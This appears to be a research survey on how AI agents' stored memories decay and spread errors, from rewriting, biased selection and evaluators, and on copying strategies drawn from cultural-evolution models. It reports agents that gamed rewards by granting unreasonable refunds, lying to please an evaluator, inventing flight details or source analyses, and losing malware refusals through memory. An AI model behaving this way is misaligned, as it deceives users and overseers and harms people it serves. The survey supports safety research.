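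To test whether long prompts could explain the decline, the researchers also padded prompts with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by less than four points. An automatic method for improving prompts recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the prompt it selected included an instruction to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint".

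Newer models showed a similar pattern. The researchers ran four of them as coding agents that could freely inspect, revise and delete their own memory, and tested each on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, but Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its starting level. GPT-5.5 improved by only one puzzle. Measuring each decline from the best of several checkpoints also exaggerates it, because the highest score probably includes some luck. The 22-point drops for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are probably too large for luck alone to explain.

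Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested which part of the update caused the damage. They gave GPT-5.4 the same 400 puzzles in the same order each time and changed only what it could do to its notes.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
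| Add notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without any memory the model scored 38.6%, so even the worst memory here was slightly better than none. Editing notes in place did harm, while deleting them helped. Old notes also made new ones worse, since hiding the old ones brought a large gain. Hiding them helped only when the memory was updated after every puzzle, not when the model received eight puzzles at a time. Hiding the notes also left the model unable to spot duplicates, so the memory grew until it no longer fitted in the prompt. The three middle rows have no error margins, so small differences between them mean little.

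### How a good lesson goes bad

The puzzles came from six families, each with its own rule for choosing which shapes to change. When the model was forced to write lessons at every step, it regularly merged experiences from different families. In one case, ten passes through 19 puzzles left a single lesson, about finding a frame and hollowing out the shapes inside it. The researchers then gave the model a puzzle whose rule was to erase everything of one colour. It solved all ten test grids with a short program when it did not have the lesson, but with the lesson it treated that colour as the frame and failed all ten.

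Rewriting also removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. Suppose the certificate note had started out as a careful one:

| Version | Text | What the rewrite removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The test server on this machine has a home-made certificate. When connecting to it, turn off the certificate check in the test settings." | Nothing yet |
| Rewrite 1, after another project with a similar server | "Test servers often have home-made certificates. Turn off the certificate check in the test settings." | Which server the advice was for |
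| Rewrite 2, to save space | "If a home-made certificate makes a connection fail, turn off the certificate check." | The limit to test servers and test settings |
| Rewrite 3, after merging with a note on network faults | "If a connection fails, turn off the certificate check and try again." | The cause of the failure |

Each rewrite looks reasonable compared with the version before it. The model writing the third one never sees the words "test server", so it has no reason to put them back. The note also now draws on three projects instead of one, which a successor may take as stronger support. The last version would lead the payment agent to expose card details whenever the network was slow.

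A real lesson changed in a similar way on ALFWorld under ExpeL, a method in which a model edits its rules and votes on them. The lesson began as a rule for tasks where the agent must examine one object with another, such as a lamp: find both objects, then use the direct action. After 80 rounds, the rule was to choose the simplest action with the fewest prerequisites. After 200, it was to prefer actions that advance the current goal, which any agent already does. Its votes rose from 28 to 46 to 99 because the software kept the old votes each time the model replaced the text.

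Losing the conditions under which a lesson applies matters most when tasks vary. On 15 tasks from ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, an agent that kept adding to one shared memory scored 203 points lower than an agent that wrote fresh lessons for each task. According to a language model acting as judge, the shared memory gathered overgeneral notes about five times as fast. One such note recommended using a lighter or an oven to change a substance's state, which doesn't work for freezing.

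A narrow run of experience causes the opposite problem. When the researchers kept giving the model puzzles from a single family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Some notes from ALFWorld show how this can look. One, about heating an object and putting it somewhere, included the instruction to place the hot mug in the cabinet, although other tasks of that type call for a shelf or a countertop. Biased scoring of experience can narrow a memory in the same way, because the scores determine which episodes the model sees.

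### Why some condensing is still needed

A store of raw episodes grows without limit. In the padding tests, 1,200 puzzles with their solutions took up about 733,000 tokens, or about 610 each. A million-token prompt would be full after about 1,600 puzzles, and a coding session can be many times longer than a puzzle. Choosing a few episodes for each task keeps the prompt short, but the store keeps growing, and a successor that finds ten similar episodes still has to work out what they have in common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need abstraction.

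Condensing can also make information easier to find. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) reports that an agent with a text memory recalled 14% of what it was tested on when the memory was never rewritten, and 76% with clean rewriting. For questions that drew on several sessions, recall rose from 0% to 71%. These figures are averages over only three histories, and they measure recall, which is different from solving new problems. Still, they are evidence against a blanket rule of never rewriting.

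The right amount of condensing may depend on which model reads the notes. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that IBM uses in its own agent products. The system extracts one to three lessons from each episode, then merges them into guidelines that record how many lessons went into each. A strong model kept improving as the researchers added guidelines, and they conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model. However, one guideline based on many lessons made results worse, and the merging step silently dropped the record of where guidelines came from.

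### When to condense and what to keep

Waiting for more evidence before condensing seems to help. In the ten-run tests with forced consolidation, accuracy after 400 puzzles was 43.2% when the model updated its memory after every puzzle and 59.0% when it did so after every 32. A larger batch gives the model more chance to see which episodes belong together. Grouping the episodes by task type first also helped. Delay also allows the condensing to happen while the agent is idle, and *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that the computation is then amortized over later tasks.

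The evidence for keeping the episodes is stronger than the evidence for letting the model decide when to replace them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend that agents choose when to consolidate, and in their first runs this worked better than forcing them. In the ten-run repetition, however, agents with a choice finished ahead only when they updated after every puzzle. With batches of 8 or 32, the agents forced to consolidate had higher final scores.

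A developer can also test a new lesson before storing it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that such tests can expose unsafe lessons, and that narrowing a lesson's scope can repair some harmful ones while keeping their useful content. A suitable test for the certificate note would include a connection to a server impersonating the payment company.

Some parts of a note need protection from later rewriting. *Use and Disuse* (2026) gives a model different instructions for two kinds of text. The story of what the agent did loses detail each time the model retells it. When the model passes on extracted facts, it keeps every identifying detail, though a later statement may correct them. This would have kept "on this machine" in the certificate note. But the model does not recheck old facts, so a false one could last until something contradicts it.

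A lesson is easier to check and repair if the developer stores these things with it:

- the conditions under which it worked, in a separate field that a summary cannot shorten;
- links to the episodes behind it, including any in which it failed;
- the date, and the versions of the model and software involved;
- counts of success and failure for the current wording, starting again from zero when the meaning changes;
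- the previous wording, so that someone can undo a bad rewrite.

Ordinary software can copy most of these fields forward unchanged, which is safer than asking a model to repeat them in every rewrite.

Several signs of decay can be seen in a memory's text. The most obvious is a sudden drop in length. In one ALFWorld run, a model merged 50 notes totaling 48,506 characters into a single note of 1,960 characters, and three models that read the result each completed between 6 and 13 fewer of 48 tasks. Another sign is repetition. In a second run, GPT-5.4 wrote a good set of notes and a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, updated it 200 times. By the end, 21 of the 38 notes opened with the same advice about a desk lamp, which mattered for only 8 of the 48 test tasks. The best of the models reading those notes fell from 41 completed tasks to 22, compared with 19 when it had no memory.

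A memory can also lose whole subjects. After 250 puzzles from six families, one memory held only two lessons, both about the same family. Vague words may also replace concrete ones. One lesson originally referred to "max size" and, after 50 rewrites, to a "derived per-object numeric attribute".

Other faults appear only when an agent uses the notes, so a developer should compare its results with those of an agent that has no memory and one that reads the original episodes. If the agent with the notes does worse, removing one note at a time can help find the cause. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used this method on a WebShop memory of eight templates. One template was an instruction to keep turning pages until a suitable product appeared, with no definition of "suitable" and no rule for when to stop. Deleting it raised GPT-5.4-mini's fully correct purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 and reduced its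 page turns from 421 to 181.

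## Selecting which memories survive

Only some of an agent's notes reach a successor. Software, a model or a person decides which entries to store, show, merge or delete. These choices can remove mistakes, but they can also favour them, because a mistaken note sometimes looks more useful than a correct one.

### Four points of selection

Selection acts on a memory store at four points:

- Admission: a rule accepts or refuses a new entry.
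- Ranking at retrieval: for each task, the software sorts the stored entries, usually by similarity to the task, and shows the model the top few. An entry that never ranks high enough has no effect, even though it is still in the store.
- Merging: a model combines several entries and so decides whose wording and conditions survive. This rewriting can do damage even when every entry was sound.
- Deletion: a rule removes entries that are old, unused or apparently harmful.

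Agents use high-ranking entries more often, so a rule that deletes unused entries will keep them whether or not they helped. Many errors also remain even with better ranking. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents use what they remember, 61–62% of the errors made with three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the memory it needed.

### What each criterion lets through

| Criterion | Entries it keeps | Errors it lets through |
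|---|---|---|
| Task success | Lessons from attempts that passed | Lucky successes, and successes that broke a rule |
| A model's score | Lessons that a model judges sound | Plausible mistakes, especially ones the judge would make too |
| Frequency of use | Entries that agents often retrieve | Popular mistakes, while rare but vital warnings disappear |
| Age | Recent entries | New mistakes, while older conditions and exceptions disappear |
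| Human approval | Entries that a person accepts | Mistakes the person cannot recognise, and advice that pleases at first |

The note about turning off the certificate check could pass all five. The tests succeeded, the advice sounds reasonable, connections fail often, the note is recent, and a developer who wanted the tests to pass may approve it.

Task success is the most tempting criterion for keeping a memory because software can often check it automatically, but an agent can complete a task while breaking procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 131 cases in which three models completed an airline customer-service task but a judging model flagged a breach of procedure. The faults included incorrect refund amounts and invented flight details. Some tasks also counted as successes by accident, because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the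 same message, before the agent could act.

A lesson drawn from a lucky success can mislead later agents. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list a user's code repositories with more than 100 stars. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model writing the lesson had access to that answer, and it advised later agents to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. Agents on three related tasks retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each task, although the correct answers named repositories. In a later version, the lesson explained how to sort the repositories and check their stars, and all 24 attempts succeeded. By then the developers had excluded lucky successes and hidden the correct answer from the model writing the lessons, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered.

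When no answer key exists, a model often does the scoring. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reviews evidence that models tend to prefer text resembling their own, and that models better at recognising their own text prefer it more strongly. An agent that scores its own work can therefore fill its memory with its own habits. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a study in which agents scored their own wrong episodes too highly and then reused those episodes.

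A memory's frequency and age don't directly show whether it is true. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that neither similarity to the task nor past success guarantees that a memory will help now. Models are also poor at noticing that a memory is no longer valid. The best score only about 55% at this, according to work cited in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026).

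People make a different kind of mistake when selecting memories, because they may approve advice based only on its short-term effect. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that remembers caffeine as a headache remedy because a user reported immediate relief.

Developers can combine criteria. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) scores each candidate memory on its usefulness, the system's confidence in it, its novelty, its recency and its type of content. The combined score reached an F1 of 0.583. F1 combines two shares: how many of the admitted entries should have been admitted, and how many of the entries that should have been admitted were. If the two shares were equal, about four in ten admitted entries should have been left out. The type of content was the strongest signal.

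Another approach measures how a memory entry changes an agent's behaviour. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), an agent returns to the decision that produced a lesson and makes it again with and without the lesson. Most lessons barely changed the agent's choice. Those that did could reinforce a failed action as well as a successful one, so a large effect justifies admitting a lesson only if it favours successful actions.

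### Wrong cases breed wrong cases

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how rules for adding and deleting memories affect agents over long runs. One of its three agents wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path a few seconds ahead, and the third identified attacks on a computer network. Each agent retrieved one to four similar past cases as examples, and most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

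The researchers found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A second test with the driving agent provides better evidence. The researchers kept the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored paths with the paths the cars had actually taken. Performance rose at once, so the errors in the stored paths had been lowering it.

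An error can then multiply. The agent copies a wrong case, the software stores the result, and the next similar task has two wrong cases to draw on. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which an error affects what an agent does, from reproduction, in which the agent's experience leads a model to write the error into a new lesson.

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding attempts to an agent's memory. The first kept the starting memory fixed, and the second stored every attempt. The third, a coarse rule, let a model decide which attempts to store, and for the hospital agent this decision was based on the agent's own signal that it had finished. The fourth, a strict rule, stored only outputs that matched the correct answer or, for driving, came close enough to the real path.

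| Admission rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Coarse | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than adding nothing, most clearly on the first two tasks. In the driving test, the coarse and strict rules ended with almost the same number of entries (1,161 and 1,178), but the strict rule's success rate was 14 points higher because it kept different cases. As the run went on, errors in the stored paths harmed the agent's performance more when it stored everything or used the coarse rule, but less when it used the strict rule.

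The researchers call the strict rule human evaluation, but they simulated it with an answer key. A real reviewer would make mistakes, and an agent doing new work usually has no answer key, so the strict rule's results show the most that careful selection might achieve.

They also tested three deletion rules. One removed entries that agents had rarely or never retrieved during a set period. Another removed entries that agents had retrieved several times with poor average results. The third combined the two. The paper's formula for the combined rule would delete only entries that meet both criteria, but the much smaller stores it reports suggest that meeting either was enough. The table shows performance with the strict evaluator and the number of entries left at the end.

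| Deletion rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Rarely used | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Most entries were therefore unnecessary. Deleting entries with poor results helped on all three tasks, which the researchers attribute to removing cases that looked similar to new tasks but gave little useful guidance. A bad evaluator, however, admits wrong cases and later deletes right ones. With the coarse evaluator, the same deletion rule lowered driving performance from 37.0% to 34.0% and attack detection from 60.7% to 53.1%.

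The rule also acts late, because an entry must be used in about five tasks before its record counts against it. That would be too many if each task exposed customers' card details. When the agent reads four cases at once, the rule can also penalize a good entry for a failure caused by a bad one.

Deleting a wrong entry may leave a gap in what the agent knows. *StateWise* (2026) tested 150 cases, varying only whether one record was correct, wrong or missing. The wrong record reduced task success and led to unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm, but the agent then lacked information it needed to finish the task.

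### Rewarded behaviour that weakens safety

A filter can work as designed and still make an agent less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that changed through their own experience, with no attacker involved. One coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on 50 real programming problems and condensed its experience into strategies. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%, so the memory was worth keeping if judged by task success.

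The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious software. With the memory, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The memory held experience from ordinary repair work, and the selection process had not tested whether the agent would still refuse such requests.

This comparison changed the instructions as well as the memory. The prompt without memory was a single sentence describing a helpful coding assistant. The prompt with memory also encouraged the model to use past strategies to complete the current task, and some of the drop may come from that encouragement. When the model was instead told to treat memories as reference only and decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9%, which recovered only part of the lost safety, and the agent's score on ordinary problems stayed at 60%.

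In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent memories of six past episodes, three rated as successes and three as failures, in which questionable behaviour had tended to earn the better ratings. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without these memories. With them, in one run, a model judge found GPT-5's responses unsafe in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 39. Human judges scored the same run and disagreed with the model judge on at most two cases per model.

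In one memory, a medical agent had received good ratings for reassuring patients and poor ratings for sending them to hospital. When a user reported a gunshot wound, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4 sent the user to the emergency room, reasoning that the poor ratings probably came from minor complaints. The researchers wrote the memories to create such conflicts, so the results show how easily the models could be misled, but not how often agents would build up such memories by themselves.

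In a third experiment, a customer-service agent's memory grew as it dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and that single episode led it to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

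The evaluators in these simulations could be very strange. In one prompt printed in the paper, a customer asking about a drone must give a high score only if the agent lies about what the drone can do. An evaluator like this teaches dishonesty as surely as an attacker would, even though no outsider tampered with the memory.

### Does an evaluator's bias reach later agents?

Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tried to isolate the effect of an evaluator's preferences on a later agent. A source agent wrote four answers to each question, and the evaluator chose which one to store. A second agent then read the stored answers while working on new questions. If the evaluator preferred long answers, the second agent might write longer answers too, without being rewarded for length.

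The biased evaluator's score was

E<sub>biased</sub> = E<sub>clean</sub> + αb,

where E<sub>clean</sub> is the quality of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1, b is the answer's length measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and α is the strength of the bias. Liu set α to 1, so one extra standard deviation of length was worth as much as the whole range from worst to best quality.

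Liu measured the effect by comparing the scores of agents that read the biased memory with those of agents that read a clean one. Liu used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which the scores in one set must change to match the other set. For example, if one set is 10 and 20 and the other is 12 and 26, the distance is (2 + 6)/2 = 4.

With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18 (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10) when merging lost no information. When a model merged the entries by summarising them, the distance fell to 2.03 (interval 0.10 to 3.30). Summarising shortens text, so it would remove much of a bias towards length. It may be less effective against a bias expressed in particular phrases. In one check, phrases appealing to authority, such as "studies show", rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per hundred words after summarising.

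Two other models showed no effect, with a distance of 0.00 for DeepSeek V4-Pro in three runs and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one. A bias towards authority phrases did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract still quotes a distance of 11.45 for authority bias, but this came from an earlier run that Liu could not replicate.

The positive result also has problems. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as the paper states, a distance of 13 must be in some other unit, which the paper does not explain. The stored answers averaged 298 words under the biased evaluator and 290 under the clean one, a very small difference for such a strong preference. This may be because the model, at the setting Liu reports using, gives nearly the same answer every time, which would leave the evaluator little to choose between. The paper also gives the distance for length bias as 13.18, 6.82 and 9.7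 in different places.

Some of the null results are equally hard to interpret. In several of the authority runs, the candidate answers scored about the same regardless of how many authority phrases they contained, so the evaluator may have put no bias into the memory for later agents to inherit. Liu worked alone, and no independent group is known to have repeated the experiment. The experiment supports the possibility that a length preference can pass through memory in one older model, but gives no reason to expect the same in agents generally.

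### Who may admit an entry to shared memory

In a team of agents, one agent's mistake becomes everyone's when it enters the shared store. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that developers should state openly who has the power to admit an entry. They describe four arrangements:

- Entries persist without any deliberate check, so plausible falsehoods persist too.
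- People write principles and software applies them, which leaves gaps wherever the principles are silent.
- Tests or measurements decide, which works for anything measurable but invites agents to exploit the measure.
- A person or an agreed process approves each entry. This can take account of honesty and good judgment, but it is slow and inherits the approver's own biases.

Cuadros and colleagues call the last arrangement artificial selection, the term for breeders choosing which animals will have offspring. They prefer automatic selection where good tests exist.

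Their design also limits how much needs approval. Each agent keeps private notes for its role, current projects have temporary notes, and an archive holds background material. Only entries proposed for the shared store go through full review, with evidence attached. The store records who drafted each accepted entry, who approved it and which version it replaced. When an entry proves false, the operator marks it as superseded but keeps it, so later agents can learn that it failed. An agent proposing the certificate note would have to show where the note had worked, and a reviewer would see that the only evidence came from one local test server.

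The evidence comes from a single running system. In April 2026 its store held eight approved principles and 12 records of events, 10 of which the operator had approved and two of which were awaiting a decision. Before the rules existed, three false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. Under the new rules, reviewers rejected one version of the system's registry and accepted a corrected one. After the rules were in place, an agent invented an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the failure and approved a principle that agents should abstain when they don't know.

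These records show that a team can operate such a system and keep its rejections visible, but not that the system reduces errors. Nobody counted how many entries were checked to find the three false ones, or compared the system with an automatic filter. The totals also list no rejected events or principles, so they give little idea of how strict the approval is.

Human approval is also hard to scale. Reviewing 1,000 candidate lessons at two minutes each would take a person more than 33 hours, so in practice a model usually chooses which ones the person sees. *MemoSync* (2026), which studies how developers and agents manage memory together, warns that this selection can carry the model's biases into the person's judgment. It recommends showing the person which memories the agent left out and why.

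### A filter that shares the agent's bias

Suppose agents have written 1,000 candidate lessons, of which 10% are wrong. A filter admits 90% of the correct lessons and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 810 correct lessons and 30 wrong ones, so 30/840, or 3.6%, of the store is wrong. In general, if a share w of the candidates is wrong, and the filter passes a share g of the correct ones and b of the wrong ones, the wrong share of the store is

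wb / (wb + (1 − w)g).

The filter has removed 70 mistakes, but also 90 correct lessons. A second filter with the same pass rates, and errors independent of the first's, would cut the share of mistakes among the remaining lessons to 1.2%.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 wrong lessons are chance slips and 60 come from a bias that the filter shares with the agents. The filter still admits only 30% of the slips, but it admits 90% of the biased lessons because the shared bias makes it rate them as correct.

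| Lessons | Candidates | Kept by an unbiased filter | Kept by a filter that shares the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Wrong by chance | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong through bias | 60 | 18 | 54 |
| Share of the store that is wrong | 10% | 3.6% | 7.5% |

The biased filter leaves twice as large a share of wrong lessons as the unbiased one, and 82% of the remaining mistakes are in the same direction. A second filter with the same bias would cut the share of wrong lessons only to 6.7%. Adding more such filters could never bring it below 6.25%, because they discard correct and biased lessons at the same rate.

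A successor may also encounter these mistakes far more often than the average rate. If all 60 biased lessons and 60 of the correct ones are about failed connections, the filter keeps 54 of each, and an agent that looks up failed connections will find wrong advice half the time. Experience-following makes the agent likely to act on that advice unless it has learned when to distrust what it retrieves.

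Real models share errors, though how much depends on the models and the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. That suggests using a judge from another company, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another when each judge's vote counted as separate evidence, but not when the analysis allowed for shared errors.

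A judge model doesn't always favour agents from its own model family. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient towards the failures of a Claude agent and GPT-6 Sol towards those of GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini was harder on GPT-4o, even though both come from the same company. The four judges' biases differed in direction, so requiring at least three to accept a result partly cancelled them out.

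A check based on different information can remove more of the wrong lessons. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* recommends scoring what external systems record rather than the agent's account of what it did. Suppose such a check examines the 876 lessons that the biased filter kept, and again passes 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, with biased lessons passing at the same 30% rate. The share of wrong lessons then falls from 7.5% to 2.6%, whereas a second filter with the agents' bias would have left it at 6.7%.

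## Deciding when a successor should copy and when it should learn afresh

Even a carefully filtered store contains some wrong notes. A successor that retrieves a note can follow it, test it, or ignore it and work out the answer itself. Animals and people face the same choice, and researchers who study culture have modelled it for decades. In their terms, social learning is learning from others, and individual learning is learning directly from the world.

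### Rogers's paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that copying need not help a population, even though it saves individuals from trial and error. The model has two possible states of the environment and two behaviours, each suited to one state. An animal earns w + b if its behaviour suits the environment and w − b if it doesn't. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability u, after which the two states are equally likely.

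A learner always finds the right behaviour but pays bc in effort or danger, so its payoff is

w<sub>I</sub> = w + b(1 − c).

A copier adopts the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. If a share p of the population are copiers, and copying loses a fraction s of the benefit, a copier's average payoff is

w<sub>S</sub> = w + b(1 − s)(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

The payoff from copying falls as copiers become more common. A behaviour has then usually passed through several copiers since anyone last learned it from the environment, and a change in the environment may have made it useless in the meantime.

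With w = b = 1, c = 0.4, s = 0 and u = 0.1, the environment changes state about once every 20 generations.

| Share of copiers | Learner's payoff | Copier's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| 83% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 95% | 1.60 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Copiers do better than learners at first, so natural selection makes them more common until the two payoffs are equal. This happens at

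p = 1 − (1 − c)u / ((1 − u)(c − s)),

which is 83% here. The population then earns exactly what it would have earned if nobody had ever copied, a result now known as Rogers's paradox.

The averages are equal, but behaviour changes. In a population of learners every animal behaves correctly, whereas at the 83% equilibrium one copier in five is wrong, which is one animal in six overall. These mistakes offset what the population gains by learning less. A developer whose agents copied this much would spend less on computing, but its customers might be harmed by the mistakes.

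Developers can do better than natural selection because they can set the proportion of copiers and learners. In this example the average peaks at about 1.71, when 56% of agents are copiers. It would be hard to keep that share if each team configured its own agents, since any single agent would still gain by copying. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes the same tension between the individual's incentive to copy and the copiers' dependence on learners. The paradox can also persist when there are several sources to copy. In one simulation in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), people could learn from AI systems that had learned from people, and the population settled at an adaptation level of 0.578, almost the same as with individual learning alone.

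### Copy first, then test

Each animal in Rogers's model either always copies or always learns. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed copying first, testing the result, and learning afresh only if it fails. They found that this strategy always beats pure copying and typically beats pure learning. Once it is common, the other two strategies cannot spread unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying takes much more effort than learning.

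In the numerical example, suppose everyone follows this strategy and notices every failure without losing any payoff. Everyone then ends up with the correct behaviour, so the next generation has only correct behaviour to copy. A copied behaviour fails only when the environment has changed state, which happens 5% of the time. The average payoff is 2 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.98, compared with 1.60 for learners.

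The strategy also helps when learning is unreliable. In *Model 18*, an online tutorial on modelling cultural evolution, learners find the right behaviour only half the time and earn 1.30 on average. In the tutorial's formula, critical learners relearn only after the environment changes. If they also relearn after copying a mistake, as the strategy requires, 91% of them are right in the long run and they earn 1.87. Correct behaviour becomes more common because each generation keeps what works and tries again when it doesn't.

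All of this assumes that a copier can notice when it fails. Suppose the copier in the first example notices only some of its failures. When it misses one, it continues the wrong behaviour, and others then copy that behaviour.

| Failures noticed | Long-run share behaving wrongly | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.98 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.89 |
| 20% | 14% | 1.70 |
| 10% | 24% | 1.52 |
| 0% | 50% | 1.00 |

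Even quite poor testing is therefore worthwhile, since copying first beats learning as long as agents notice more than about 14% of failures. But an average can mislead, because some kinds of failure are much easier to notice than others. An agent will soon discover that a note gives the wrong location for a file. If it follows the note about turning off the certificate check, however, the connection succeeds and the tests pass, so the agent has no failure to notice. The bottom row applies to mistakes of this kind, even if the agent catches nearly all its other mistakes. Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Evolution of social learning does not explain the origin of human cumulative culture*, reach the related conclusion that culture as a whole can be adaptive if individuals can identify and discard what is harmful.

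### The social learning tournament

Mathematical models can compare only a few simple strategies. To test many more, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered a prize of €10,000 for the best strategy in a computer tournament and received 104 entries. Each simulated agent lived in a world with 100 possible behaviours, most of them worth little and a few worth a lot, and the values changed over time. In each round, an agent could do one of three things:

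- try an unknown behaviour and learn its exact value;
- observe what another agent was doing, with some risk of error;
- use a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to earn anything.

Agents with higher average earnings had more offspring, which inherited their strategy. The entries first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed all together under varied conditions.

The winner, discountmachine, came from Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. It learned almost entirely by copying, although trial and error took no more time. A version that the researchers rewrote to learn only by trial and error came last among the finalists. Copying's success surprised the organisers, particularly because 53% of observations in the first stage gave the observer no new behaviour.

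Copying worked in the tournament because the copied agents had already selected among behaviours. An agent that knows several behaviours uses the best one, so an observer sees better behaviours than it would find at random. With values distributed as in the tournament and an average of 1, a random behaviour is worth 1 on average, the better of two 1.5, and the best of five about 2.3. When Rendell and colleagues removed this filtering from the simulation, copying did badly. Readers of a memory store get the same advantage only if predecessors compared alternatives before recording one. They don't get it from a store that keeps every attempt, and a biased evaluator will select for the wrong thing.

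The winner also trusted information less as it aged. If a behaviour was worth w when the agent learned about it i rounds ago, the average behaviour is worth w<sub>est</sub>, and values change with probability p<sub>est</sub> per round, the expected value now is

w<sub>exp</sub> = w(1 − p<sub>est</sub>)<sup>i</sup> + w<sub>est</sub>(1 − (1 − p<sub>est</sub>)<sup>i</sup>).

With w = 10, w<sub>est</sub> = 2 and a 5% chance of change per round, a behaviour has an expected value of 6.8 after ten rounds and 2.6 after fifty. Old information is never worthless in this formula, but it eventually becomes little better than a guess.

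Rogers's problem remained, as strategies that did well in the tournament tended to earn less when everyone used them, because heavy copiers relied on others to discover things. Among the finalists, populations that copied more earned slightly more on average (a correlation of 0.16), but among poor strategies the relationship was strongly negative (−0.71).

*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports a later tournament, with 51 entries, in which agents could spend time improving a behaviour they already knew. Improvement always raised the behaviour's value but generally didn't benefit the agent that made it. While the population was still making progress, the best strategies improved behaviours only under certain conditions. Once behaviours were highly refined, simple copying did well. An agent lineage with a mature, successful memory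 may likewise tend to stop checking it, and the harm would become apparent only when conditions changed.

### Following the majority or the most respected

When sources disagree, a copier needs a way to choose between them. Conformist copying gives the majority more weight than its share. A simple version is to consult three random predecessors and do what at least two of them did. If a share x of the population holds a mistaken belief, the share in the next generation is

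3x<sup>2</sup> − 2x<sup>3</sup>.

If each successor copies the majority answer among three predecessors chosen at random, a mistake held by 10% of predecessors falls to 2.8% of successors, but one held by 60% rises to 64.8%. This conformist copying therefore removes rare mistakes and preserves those that most predecessors share. The shared mistakes include advice that was right until a recent change, because most predecessors learned it before the change, and errors caused by a bias they all have.

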